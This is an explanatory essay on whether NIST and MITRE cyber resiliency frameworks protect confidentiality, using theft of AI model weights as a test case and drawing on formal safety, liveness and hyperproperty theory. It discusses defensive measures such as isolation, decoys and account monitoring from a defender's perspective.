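# Cyber resiliency and the irreversible loss of secrets: the case of AI model weights

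## What cyber resiliency and confidentiality mean, and why model weights are a test case

Cyber resiliency is the ability of a computer system to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity. The definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes security standards and guidelines for government information systems. NIST's handbook *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021; Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Revision 1) gives engineers a framework for building such systems.

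The word "resiliency" mostly brings to mind attacks that break something. If criminals encrypt a hospital's records, for example, the hospital can restore them from a backup and the staff can go back to work. When an intruder steals a file by copying it, the original stays in place and the owner's system works as it did before. But the file is no longer secret, and restoring a backup cannot make it secret again.

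Artificial intelligence has raised the stakes of losing a secret irreversibly. A trained model consists largely of a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

US federal law names three properties that security should preserve, and FIPS 199 (*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*) defines them. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information and to whom it may be disclosed; a loss of confidentiality is an unauthorised disclosure. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that users can reach and use information when they need to, and Ross and colleagues describe its loss as a disruption of access or use.

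An intruder who alters the salaries in a payroll file damages its integrity, and one who locks the server holding the file damages its availability. The owner can find either problem by checking the company's own machines, and can fix it with a good copy of the file or a spare server. An intruder who copies the file damages its confidentiality. The owner can't find or repair that damage in the same way, because the copy is on someone else's machine.

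### The attacker who gets in and stays

Resiliency engineers plan for the advanced persistent threat (APT), which Ross and colleagues define as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, able to attack by several routes, including computer networks, physical access and deception. The attacker may want to steal information, undermine an organisation's work, or get into position to do either later. It keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defenders. Many such attackers are states, but the definition also covers equally capable criminal groups. Ross and colleagues exclude insiders, but caution that an outsider posing as a legitimate user may be impossible to tell from an insider.

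*Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2011) describes such an attack with a model that security analysts call the cyber kill chain. The attacker studies the target, hides malicious code in something the victim will open (such as an email attachment), delivers it, and exploits a flaw in the victim's system to install it. The installed code then takes orders from outside, which lets the attacker explore the system and spread to other machines. Only then does the attacker copy data out, corrupt it, or shut services down. The attacker may also alter logs and disguise the malware to keep a way back in. Exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a system, therefore comes late in the sequence, and the intruder may have been inside for a long time before it starts.

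Ross and colleagues assume that this adversary will breach the defences and establish a long-term presence. They reason that modern systems are so large and complex that some weakness always remains, such as an unpatched flaw, a wrong setting, an employee who can be fooled or a compromised supplier. Defenders also cannot be certain that they have removed an intruder, who may return anyway. Dwell time, the interval between an attacker's entry and discovery, can last months or years, and in the worst case the attacker is never found. Their examples include an implant in firmware, which runs before the operating system starts, and a tampered compiler, which adds malicious code to programs whose source code is unchanged.

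The resulting design rule, "assume breach", is to expect that a capable attacker will get in and stay in, and to build defences that also work from the inside. NIST announced the draft by Ross and colleagues as a turn towards defending systems from the inside out instead of from the outside in. Many resiliency measures therefore do not depend on anybody noticing the attack. For example, engineers can hinder an intruder by dividing a network into segments in advance or by letting services run only for short periods.

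Cyber resiliency does not replace ordinary security. According to MITRE, the American research corporation where Bodeau and Graubart worked, cyber security concentrates on keeping adversaries out, while cyber resiliency assumes that an advanced adversary is not easily thwarted. In MITRE's account, resiliency builds on good security practices that are already in place, including the protection of confidentiality.

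### NIST's framework

The framework is ten years older than the current handbook. Bodeau and Graubart published the first version at MITRE in September 2011 and drew on three fields. They took the four goals from resilience engineering, which deals with how systems survive disruptions and accidents, and the idea of an adaptive, persistent attacker from cyber security. The attention to an organisation's mission came from mission assurance engineering, whose practitioners try to keep an organisation's essential work going under attack.

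Bodeau and Graubart also adapted the ideas they borrowed. Writers on resilience had typically assumed a single adverse event, such as a flood or a power cut, with a clear before and after. A long intrusion campaign may have no single identifiable event. Bodeau and Graubart therefore asked defenders to pursue all four goals at the same time, since an organisation still recovering from one attack already has to anticipate the next.

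*Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2015) updated the scheme. NIST included it in its own guidance in November 2019, in *Developing Cyber Resilient Systems*, and Ross and colleagues published a revision in December 2021. Bodeau and Graubart were two of the five people who wrote the revision, which keeps most of their original design. The fourth goal, Evolve, is now called Adapt. Practices are now called techniques, and twelve of the fourteen have kept their names.

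Private organisations may use the handbook voluntarily, and Ross and colleagues expect readers to pick out and tailor the parts they need. It has four levels that matter here: goals, objectives, techniques and approaches. NIST words the goals as follows, with the last one shortened:

- Anticipate: "Maintain a state of informed preparedness for adversity."
- Withstand: "Continue essential mission or business functions despite adversity."
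- Recover: "Restore mission or business functions during and after adversity."
- Adapt: "Modify mission or business functions and/or supporting capabilities" as technology, operations and threats change.

Adversity here includes storms, equipment failures and sudden surges of use as well as attacks. An organisation can meet the Withstand goal without detecting the attacker, but it must know beforehand which of its functions are essential. Ross and colleagues consider judging how far to trust the restored functions and data a main difficulty of the Recover goal. They mention artificial intelligence under Adapt as one of the emerging technologies that may force an organisation to change.

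Three of the four definitions centre on "mission or business functions", the work the organisation has to get done. For a company that sells access to an AI model, an obvious example is answering customers' requests. Ross and colleagues describe this focus on missions as "in contrast to focusing on the protection of information", and they accept that defenders may sacrifice less important parts of a system to contain an attack and keep the essential work going.

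The eight objectives are more specific than the goals. Engineers begin their analysis with the objectives, restating each one for their particular system.

| Objective | What the system or organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prevent or Avoid | Stop an attack from succeeding, or keep adverse conditions from arising |
| Prepare | Keep realistic plans ready for the adversity it expects |
| Continue | Keep essential functions going for as long and as well as possible during adversity |
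| Constrain | Limit the damage |
| Reconstitute | Restore as much of the mission or business function as possible afterwards |
| Understand | Keep a useful picture of what the mission depends on and what state those resources are in |
| Transform | Change functions and the processes behind them so as to handle adversity better |
| Re-architect | Change the architecture of its systems for the same purpose |

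Techniques are used to reach the objectives. Ross and colleagues define a technique as a class of technologies and practices that provides some capability, and they name fourteen: Adaptive Response, Analytic Monitoring, Contextual Awareness, Coordinated Protection, Deception, Diversity, Dynamic Positioning, Non-Persistence, Privilege Restriction, Realignment, Redundancy, Segmentation, Substantiated Integrity and Unpredictability. For each technique they list two to six approaches, which are specific ways to apply it, for 50 in total. They consider the list incomplete because it covers only fairly mature technology.

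For example, a shop that keeps a protected backup of its order database uses the approach called Protected Backup and Restore, which belongs to the Redundancy technique. The backup helps the shop reconstitute its order-taking after an attack, and so recover. Some techniques work against each other, and Ross and colleagues expect engineers to make trade-offs and apply the techniques selectively.

### What model weights are

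A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. A language model receives text as numbers, combines them with its weights through many successive layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training is the long and expensive process that sets the weights. Afterward, the weights of that version stay fixed, and running the model means reading them and calculating with them. Engineers save the weights as one large file or as a numbered set of smaller files.

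The company cannot lock that file away and still sell the model's services. A machine that answers users needs the weights in its working memory because it uses them to compute every fragment of text. Some models use only part of their weights for each fragment, but that part changes from one fragment to the next, so the whole set has to be within reach. When one machine is too small, engineers spread a copy over several that work together. A company with many customers needs many such groups of machines, often in more than one data centre, and each group must hold and use its own complete copy of the secret.

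The size of the file is a multiplication:

size = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. At two bytes per weight, which is more precise, the file is two terabytes, and at half a byte it is 500 gigabytes. One trillion is an illustrative round number, and developers of closed models often do not publish how many weights their models have.

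The terabyte of weights in this example is about thirty billion times as large as a typical digital secret, a 256-bit encryption key, which occupies 32 bytes. An intruder can read a key off a screen and write it down, which nobody can do with a terabyte of numbers. However, a terabyte still fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

A thief who gets the complete file can run the model without paying for its training. The owner's account checks, usage logging, billing and content filters run on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy. The thief can also train the copy further to change how it behaves, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests.

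To run the stolen file, however, the thief needs specialised processors with enough memory. If each processor holds 100 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model needs ten of them to store the weights, plus some more memory for the calculation. The thief also needs serving software that matches how many layers the model has, how they connect, and how the model turns text into numbers. Some of this may be on the same machines as the weights, and a skilled group may be able to work out or rebuild the rest. A state or a large company could meet these needs far more easily than a lone criminal. The thief also gets only one version of one model, without the owner's staff or the next version.

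These features make weights a demanding test for a resiliency framework. Ross and colleagues count data, software and intellectual property among the assets an organisation may want to protect, and weights clearly qualify. Most of their value lies in a single file, which the owner must keep in use on many machines. After a theft, those machines keep serving customers, so an engineer who checked only whether the essential functions were running would find nothing wrong.

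Whether resiliency measures can prevent such a theft, or limit how much the thief gets, is a separate question from whether they can undo it once the copy has left the defender's systems. If a defender cuts a suspicious connection after a tenth of the file has gone through, the defender has limited the theft, but the thief still has that tenth. By contrast, a company that replaces a stolen password failed to prevent the theft but has made the stolen password useless for future logins.

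## The case that the four resiliency goals do not fit secrets

As NIST words the goals, an organisation withstands an attack if its essential work continues, and recovers if that work resumes. The theft of a secret need not interrupt any work. Ross and colleagues do count unauthorised disclosure among the effects that concern resiliency engineers, but the objection is that an organisation can lose its most valuable secret while meeting the Withstand goal, and then have nothing to restore under the Recover goal.

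Nobody appears to have published this objection to NIST's framework explicitly. The nearest statement is about model weights and does not mention resiliency. It is an entry in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, titled *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*. The entry quotes an earlier source's point that a developer cannot decommission a model whose weights have leaked, because it no longer controls the model or its use. The rest of the case has to be assembled from the text of the standard and from results in a branch of computer science about which failures a later event can repair.

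### What counts as success

"All discussions of cyber resiliency focus on assuring mission or business functions," Ross and colleagues write in their introduction. They have a good reason for not making detection a condition of the Withstand goal, because staff may miss an attack or blame its effects on a user's mistake, and a system that coped only with detected attacks would be of little use. But this means a company still meets the goal when an intruder copies its weights unnoticed, since the copying does not interrupt its business functions.

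The sample measurements support the same conclusion. For the Continue objective, which is the closest to Withstand, Ross and colleagues suggest recording how long a function performed below an acceptable level and how long after the first disruption essential functions became available again. After an undetected theft, both figures are zero, which is the best possible result.

Responding to the theft makes the figures worse. Ross and colleagues point out that the disruption may come only when defenders discover the harm and take suspect machines out of service.

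Ross and colleagues also accept that a system may have to run temporarily in an unsafe or insecure state to continue or restore its functions, depending on what its owners value most. This can be sensible for a service. A hospital might suspend a login check for an hour so that doctors can reach patients' records, but anyone who copied the records during that hour would still have them after the check was switched back on.

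According to Ross and colleagues, the best available outcome in some situations is to slow the intruder long enough for the organisation to complete its primary mission. That suits a mission with an end, such as counting the votes in an election. But a company that sells access to a model needs the weights to stay secret for as long as they are valuable, and an intruder who has been slowed can still take the whole file later.

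A company could try to fix the mismatch by adding "keep the weights secret" to its essential functions, since each organisation defines its own mission. The theft would then correctly count as a failure under the Withstand goal. But the Recover goal would require the company to restore the secrecy of a file that is on somebody else's computer.

Other organisations define resiliency in similar terms. MITRE mentions mission functions in all four goals, including Anticipate, which it describes as preparedness "to forestall compromises of mission function". It recommends backups as the foundation for recovering from an otherwise catastrophic loss. *The Cyber Resilience Compass* (2025), a guide for businesses, defines cyber resilience as an organisation's ability to minimise the impact of significant incidents on its "primary business goals and objectives".

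The business version fits secrets better, because a stolen model can damage a company's goals. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking Cyber Resilience* (2024) also counts legal liabilities from data breaches among the risks. But a company that settles the lawsuits and restores its profits has dealt only with the consequences for itself. The thief still has the data, and what the thief does with it may harm people outside the company.

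Ross and colleagues also collect a dozen or so definitions of resilience, for nations, communities, power grids and computer networks, and nearly all of them concern disruptions. One, from resilience engineering, describes recovery as "restoring the pre-disruption state as closely as possible". Before a secret is stolen, that state includes the thief's ignorance of it, which the owner cannot restore after the theft.

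### Ransomware and a silent copy compared

Suppose that an AI laboratory serves its model from two data centres. In the first attack, a criminal gang encrypts every server in one of them, including the stored weights, and demands payment for the key. In the second, an APT uses an administrator's credentials to copy the weights out over several weeks, and then leaves. (Many real ransomware gangs also copy files before encrypting them. This one only encrypts.)

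| Goal | Ransomware encrypts the servers | An intruder silently copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | The laboratory tries to block the attack, and keeps tested backups in case it fails | The laboratory tries to block the copying; if it fails, backups do not reduce the loss |
| Withstand | The second data centre takes over the most important customers | Service never stops, so the laboratory meets the goal without doing anything |
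| Recover | Staff rebuild the servers and load the weights from a backup | Staff can rebuild the servers, but the thief keeps the copy |
| Adapt | The laboratory closes the gap and isolates its backups better | The laboratory closes the gap, which protects its next model and not the stolen one |

Ross and colleagues describe several strategies for each goal. Those under Anticipate include deterrence, avoidance and prevention, but also planning and preparation, which help when prevention has failed. Both kinds help the laboratory against ransomware, because a tested backup is most useful when an attack succeeds. Planning also helps after a theft, for instance by settling in advance who will inform the government, but it does not make the weights any more secret. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from prevention, which resiliency engineers assume will sometimes fail.

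The strategies for Withstand are absorption, deflection and discarding. Absorption means accepting damage to some parts of a system while limiting the effect on the rest. It works well for a service that runs on many interchangeable machines. If the laboratory has fifty groups of servers and ransomware disables one, the laboratory loses 2% of its capacity. But each group holds a complete copy of the weights, so a thief who reads the memory of one group gets all of them. Adding groups makes the service harder to interrupt but also gives a thief more places to steal the weights from.

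Discarding, which means removing damaged parts and replacing them or managing without them, has the same limit. Throwing away a compromised server does not affect the copy that has already left the laboratory.

Deflection is more promising. It means shifting an attack, or its effects, to a part of the system the attacker didn't target. If defenders steer an intruder to a worthless decoy file and the intruder leaves with that, the real weights stay secret. The "nothing" in the Withstand row is therefore slightly overstated, although deflection must succeed before the intruder finds the real file.

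The Recover strategies are to revert to an earlier acceptable state, reconstitute important functions, and replace damaged or suspect parts. All three change the owner's system. They are still worth doing after a theft, because the intruder may have left a way back in and may return for the next version. Under Adapt, the laboratory can correct weaknesses, harden its systems and redirect its defences towards the threats it now expects. A laboratory that trains a new model every few months gains a good deal from this, but only in protecting models that the thief does not yet have.

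One reply is that NIST's framework also has objectives, one of which, Constrain, is to limit damage of any kind. That reply concerns the time before the copy is complete. After that, a more general argument about irreparable failures can support the objection.

### Safety and liveness properties

The argument comes from research on proving that programs work correctly. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) studied programs made of several processes that run at the same time and can interleave in too many ways to test. It distinguished safety properties, which require that something not happen, from liveness properties, which require that something happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

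In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer, a storage area with room for a fixed number of them, and a consumer takes them out. "The producer never adds a message to a full buffer" is a safety property, while "the program will finish, given correct input" is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the first formal definition of liveness and set it beside a definition of safety. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, repeating the final state for ever if the program stops. A property P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. The two definitions are then, in slightly simplified notation:

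P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no run in P shares.

P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states b, some run starting with b is inside P.

According to the first definition, a run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation from that point can bring it back into P. Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable". If the requirement is that something never happens, it has failed once that thing happens, whatever follows. With a liveness property, the good event can always still occur. They quote Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope" in a footnote to illustrate this.

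"Every customer's request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. If ransomware stops the laboratory's service for three days, the laboratory can still answer the waiting requests on the fourth. "No complete copy of the weights reaches an unauthorised machine" is a safety property. Once one does, the violation is permanent, however well the staff respond.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example that closely resembles exfiltration. The policy forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read from a file. The paper classes this policy as a safety property because "the network write can never be undone". Access control, which requires every operation to match the requester's rights, is a safety property for the same reason.

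To prove a safety property, Lamport shows that a condition holds when the program starts and that no single step can make it false. For the weights, the condition would be that no unauthorised machine holds a full copy. It is true when training ends, and every later software update, administrator's login and repair must keep it true, as must every step an intruder takes inside the system. A recovery plan, by contrast, can tolerate a bad step if somebody corrects it afterwards.

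Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The laboratory's full requirement has both parts, since it must keep answering customers (liveness) and never let the weights out (safety). According to the case against the framework, Recover belongs to the liveness part, and none of the four goals requires that a secret never get out.

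Service does not match liveness exactly, however. Liveness requires only that an answer arrive eventually, but customers want a time limit. If the laboratory promises an answer within one second, the promise is a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be corrected later. Read strictly, the Withstand goal is also closer to safety than to liveness, since it requires a function to continue and any stoppage violates it. Some failures of service are therefore as irremediable, in the formal sense, as a theft. In practice, the laboratory can answer new requests as well as before once an outage ends, but after a theft the whole file remains exposed.

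### Why secrecy concerns sets of runs

Safety properties in this sense apply to one run at a time. That is enough for the theft of a whole file, because the run includes the moment the file reaches the wrong machine. Many leaks are harder to detect. Suppose a program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and it prints 1. If it would print 1 whatever the secret was, it has revealed nothing, but if it printed the secret, it has revealed everything. To tell which happened, one has to know what the program would have printed in a different run, where the secret was 0.

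Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a security policy as a set of sets of runs, which they call a hyperproperty. Each set contains all the runs of one system that the policy permits. A standard example is noninterference, which requires that commands from high-clearance users not affect what low-clearance users can observe. A run is acceptable only if the system also has a matching run without the high-clearance commands.

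All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties, not properties of single runs. They do not claim this is true of every such policy, because researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow policy.

They then extend the idea of an irremediable event. A tester who can watch a system and restart it at any time will have, after a finite time, a finite collection of partial runs. A policy belongs to the class they call hypersafety if, for every system that breaks it, some such collection proves the violation. Longer or additional runs cannot then clear the system.

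| Policy | What it requires | What proves a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No network write after a file read | No run contains a read followed by a write | One run |
| Observational determinism | Runs that look alike to the public at the start go on looking alike | Two runs |
| Splitting a secret into k shares | The system never gives out all k shares across its runs | At most k runs |
| Generalised noninterference | Everything the public can observe is compatible with every possible secret input | No finite collection of runs |

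In the third policy, the owner splits a secret into k pieces, all of which are needed to rebuild it. If the system gives out a different piece in each of k runs, each run looks harmless by itself, but together they reveal the secret. The failure cannot be remedied, even though no single run contains it.

The fourth is a possibilistic policy. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all such policies are hyperliveness rather than hypersafety, which means that any finite collection of partial runs could come from some system that obeys the policy.

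Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference with a small system that chooses freely between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it is the secret. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system meets the possibilistic requirement that possible outputs not depend on the secret. But it violates observational determinism, because two runs that begin alike can print different bits.

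Suppose a programmer narrows the choice so that the system always prints the secret bit. Every run of the new version was already possible in the old one, but the new version reveals the secret. Removing runs from a system can therefore break a possibilistic policy but never a hypersafety policy.

The "remedy" in the fourth row is learning more about what the system could have done. A tester who has seen some suspicious runs cannot rule out that the system also has other runs, which would make the outputs uninformative. Discovering such runs does not repair a leak or let an owner take a file back from a thief. The exception makes no difference for the theft of a complete set of weights, because that violation shows up in a single run.

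Clarkson and Schneider's treatment of service is more useful to the case against the resiliency goals. They consider a policy that the average response time over all of a system's runs must not exceed one second. This policy is an example of hyperliveness because enough fast responses can bring the average within the limit, however slow the earlier ones were. A company whose contract specifies an average can make up for a bad week in the same way, but a year without thefts does not make up for the theft of one complete copy of a model's weights.

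### Degree, time and value

Under these definitions a policy either holds or fails, which is a particular problem for model weights. A model's answers depend on its weights, so replacing the weights would change the answers customers get. Under strict noninterference, with the weights as the secret, every answer the laboratory sells is therefore a leak, as is the loss of the whole file. No company could obey such a policy and stay in business. It has to permit some flow of information and forbid the rest, so it needs a way to measure how much gets out.

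Researchers on quantitative information flow measure how much a program reveals. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) used Clarkson and Schneider's classes to sort the problems of checking this amount, and not all of them belonged to the safety class. A limit on the amount of leakage can therefore be a formal policy too. But the amount leaked is a poor guide to the harm. Thirty-two bytes may be an entire encryption key, which unlocks everything it protects, or a useless fragment of a model.

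The definitions also don't account for when events happen unless the policy explicitly includes time. A safety violation is permanent because no later event can change the fact that the copy left. Whether the copy still does harm a year later depends on whether the thief can run the model, what the thief wants it for, and what better models exist by then, none of which appears in the sequence of states. The irremediable violation in the formal argument is the disclosure. Showing that the harm is also irremediable requires further evidence.

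The same omission can make recovery look better than it is, because a service that comes back after ten years still satisfies "eventually". It also means that a password counts as disclosed forever, even if its owner replaced it within a minute, before anyone could use it.

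## The case that cyber resiliency already protects confidentiality

A defender of NIST's framework can reply that the four goals are only its top level, and that the levels below them deal with theft. Ron Ross, the handbook's first author, also treats limiting theft as part of resiliency. In CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*, he distinguishes keeping attackers out from responding once they are in, when defenders try to "limit the damage they can do or the data they can steal".

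In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ross also compared a resilient system to a house where burglars who get through the front door find a vault or a safe in every room, which describes protecting secrets. But in the same interview he summed up resiliency as the ability to absorb an attack and keep the system operating, "even if it's not in a perfect state". The framework's main author therefore gives some support to both readings of it.

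### The Constrain objective

The argument rests mainly on the Constrain objective, which is to limit damage. Ross and colleagues apply it to critical or high-value assets, including those that contain or process sensitive information. They also count a loss of confidentiality as harm, so the theft of a file is damage that a resiliency engineer is supposed to limit.

Engineers restate each objective for their own system, so an AI laboratory could restate Constrain as "an intruder who controls one machine can reach as little of the weights as possible". It could restate Prevent or Avoid as "no unauthorised machine ever holds a complete copy", which is the safety property that the four goals lack. The framework can therefore include a secrecy requirement if engineers add one.

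Writing it in would also change what the laboratory measures. A silent theft causes no downtime, so the laboratory could instead record the share of the weights that each administrator's account can reach. If one account opens every server, that account's figure is 100%, and an engineer can see the problem before any attack.

However, the handbook is voluntary, and a company that restates the objectives purely in terms of uptime has still followed it. The Constrain objective also suits some secrets better than others. A hospital that separates the records of twenty equally large wards can limit an intruder in one ward to 5% of the records. An ordinary AI service has no such division, because each group of servers holds all the weights. Reconstitute, the objective that deals with the aftermath, is about restoring functions, like the Recover goal.

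### NIST's requirements for sensitive government information

SP 800-172, another NIST publication, provides better evidence that the agency uses resiliency to protect secrets. It deals with controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard or to share only within limits. Government contractors hold a lot of CUI, such as technical drawings of military equipment.

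A companion publication, SP 800-171, contains the basic requirements for contractors' systems. When NIST released the first edition of SP 800-172 in 2021, it explained that these were not designed to fully address high-end threats such as an APT. SP 800-172 adds stricter requirements for CUI connected with a critical programme or a high-value asset. The current edition is Revision 3, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). Its requirements bind a company only if a federal agency puts them into a contract or similar agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select all of them.

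These rules would apply to an AI company's weights only through such an agreement. SP 800-172 matters to the argument about the framework because it shows what NIST's own staff think resiliency can do to protect a secret.

The 2021 edition of NIST SP 800-172 had 35 requirements, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-172 Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. Its only objective was confidentiality. Revision 3 added integrity and availability. Petronella Tech's *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026), a security contractor's summary, attributes this change to real campaigns that combine theft with sabotage.

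The revision is also much longer. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* gives a total of 115, which equals the original 35 plus the 80 new ones. That total therefore probably includes the 12 withdrawn requirements, which would leave 103 in force. The US defence department has not yet switched to the new edition, and the top level of its contractor certification scheme still uses 24 requirements from 2021, when confidentiality was the only objective.

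Both editions combine three strategies:

- Penetration-resistant architecture gives an adversary fewer chances to break into a system and to stay there.
- Damage-limiting operations help an organisation detect successful break-ins and limit their effects, including the effects of break-ins that nobody detects.
- Cyber resiliency, which the 2021 edition called "cyber resiliency and survivability", has essentially the same definition as in the handbook.

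The best argument for the reply comes from the 2021 edition. If confidentiality was the only objective, NIST had little reason to make resiliency one of the strategies unless it thought resiliency helped keep information secret.

But cyber resiliency may protect confidentiality indirectly. The public draft of Revision 3 of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) includes in its scope the integrity and availability of "the means used to achieve confidentiality protection". Suppose a laboratory has a server that checks every request to read the weights, and an intruder tries to crash it or alter its list of authorised users. A resilient server keeps working and keeps the correct list, which protects the weights. Although the server can withstand the attack and recover from it, it can't recover a copy of the weights that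 an intruder has already taken.

The 2026 edition is weaker evidence than the one it replaced. Its objectives now also include integrity and availability, so NIST may include a resiliency requirement for reasons unrelated to confidentiality.

The division into three strategies also gives the critics an argument. To protect secrets from an APT, NIST combined resiliency with one strategy for keeping the attacker out and another for limiting the damage. Ross and Pillitteri also say that the resiliency strategy is meant to let organisations achieve their missions or business objectives in a contested environment, which is the emphasis the critics object to.

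A defender of this view can answer that SP 800-172 uses "cyber resiliency" more narrowly than the handbook does. The handbook's techniques include segmentation, restriction of privileges and monitoring, which cover much of what SP 800-172 assigns to its other two strategies. NIST used the broader sense when it announced Revision 3, saying that the requirements as a whole "support cyber resiliency objectives".

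Part of the dispute is therefore about what "resiliency" means. In the broad sense, it includes most of the precautions an organisation can take inside its own network, and it clearly helps to protect secrets. In the narrow sense, it is one of three strategies, and Ross and Pillitteri caution against choosing requirements from only one of them.

### What the requirements do to an attacker

For each requirement, SP 800-172 lists the strategies it serves and the effects it could have on an adversary. The effects come from the handbook by Ross and colleagues, who sort them under five headings. The examples here apply these effects to model weights.

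| Adversary effect | What the defence does | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Discourages the attacker, steers the attack elsewhere or supplies false information | The intruder copies a fake weights file |
| Preclude | Removes the conditions the attack needs, or keeps it from having any impact | The machines that store the weights have no route to the internet |
| Impede | Makes the attack slower, more laborious or confined to fewer resources | Two administrators must approve every export of weights |
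| Limit | Reduces how long the harm lasts or how far it extends | Staff cut the connection when half the file has gone |
| Expose | Shows defenders that an attack is happening or has happened, and how it works | An alarm goes off when one account reads every part of the weights |

These effects can reduce risk by making an attack less likely to occur, less likely to cause harm if it does, or less harmful. One requirement can have several effects, and Ross and Pillitteri advise organisations to aim for as broad a set as their missions allow.

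Three requirements from the September 2025 draft illustrate the scheme. NIST invited comments until 14 November on the strategies and effects it had assigned, so some may differ in the final edition.

The first example is isolation, which requires an organisation to separate flows of CUI from other traffic, either physically or logically (by software rules on shared equipment). A laboratory could move its weights from the training machines to the servers over a network that carries no email or web traffic. An intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop would then have to break into a machine on that network before reaching the weights. Ross and Pillitteri assign this requirement to penetration-resistant architecture and list its effects as Preclude and Impede.

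Another requirement is to monitor accounts for unusual use, such as activity at odd hours or from a place unusual for the user. If an engineer's account starts reading weights files at three in the morning from a foreign address, the security staff receive a report. This requirement belongs to damage-limiting operations, and its only effect is Expose. The report does not stop the copying, so the outcome depends on how fast somebody acts on it.

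Decoys best support the view that cyber resiliency already protects confidentiality, because Ross and Pillitteri assign them both to damage-limiting operations and to cyber resiliency. A decoy is a part of the system that exists only to be attacked. The laboratory might set up a storage server with a tempting name and a fake weights file. Employees have no reason to open the file, so anyone who does is a suspect. The decoy needs some isolation, or malicious code that lands on it could spread to the real servers.

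Decoys are labelled Expose, because they detect an attacker, and Limit, because they reduce the damage. Ross and Pillitteri also write that decoys deflect attacks from the systems an organisation uses for its work. That sounds like Redirect, but decoys don't have that label.

### How many requirements count as resiliency

The access-control requirements govern who may read information and where it may go, so they are a good place to check how much of that protection NIST attributes to cyber resiliency. The draft has 16 of these requirements in force, and none has the cyber resiliency label. Thirteen serve only penetration-resistant architecture, two serve both that and damage-limiting operations, and one, the monitoring of unusual account use, serves only damage-limiting operations.

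Seven of the thirteen control the movement of information within a system or between security domains, which are areas under different security rules. These seven come closest to rules against exfiltration. One of them has organisations filter data before letting it pass, and the filter can check a file's length, type and any hidden content. Such a filter would easily recognise a terabyte of weights sent in one piece, but a thief could send it in smaller pieces.

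Access Control is only one of 17 requirement families. The resiliency label does appear on requirements that can reduce disclosure, including decoys, which belong to the System and Communications Protection family. But it appears on none of the requirements in Access Control, the family most directly concerned with who sees information.

The count differs greatly under the handbook's broader classification. Role-based access control, which gives people only the rights their jobs need, closely resembles the Privilege Restriction technique, and the separation of CUI flows resembles Segmentation. An engineer working from the handbook could class both as resiliency measures. A defender of the framework can therefore count many of the access-control requirements as resiliency measures, but only by using the handbook's categories instead of the labels in SP 800-172.

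The labels are also too coarse to be strong evidence. Fifteen of the 16 access-control requirements have the same two labels, Preclude and Impede, although they range from two-person approval to checks on file types. Ross and Pillitteri explain that monitoring remote access allows organisations to detect attacks, yet they do not label it Expose. The labels describe what a requirement is meant to do, but they do not measure how often attackers fail because of it.

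### MITRE's mapping to attacker behaviour

MITRE has linked resiliency measures to attacks in more detail. Its ATT&CK catalogue describes attackers' methods and groups them by purpose, or "tactic". One tactic is exfiltration, which covers ways of getting data out.

*Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021) matches the attackers' methods in ATT&CK with the security controls that the NIST handbook associates with resiliency. For each match, it identifies the effects that the control could have on the attacker. The work was done for a US Air Force Research Laboratory tool that helps engineers find gaps in a system's controls and make trade-offs among them.

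The mapping records expert judgement. Bodeau and colleagues call the effects "testable hypotheses" and describe them as potential effects that depend on whether an organisation tailors, implements and uses the control properly. MITRE was similarly cautious in its earlier *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Aid*, which identified effects that resiliency techniques could have at different stages of an attack. A match between a control and a method of exfiltration therefore means that specialists thought the control could plausibly interfere with that method, not that a reduction in theft has been measured.

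Bodeau and colleagues suggest using the hypotheses in penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into a system. For weights, a laboratory could put a worthless file of the same size on its servers and ask the testers to steal it, with a particular control switched on in some trials and off in others. It would record how much of the file got out and how long the staff took to notice. The results would apply only to that laboratory and those testers, and a state's attackers might do better, but the laboratory would have a measurement of the control's effect instead of a judgement.

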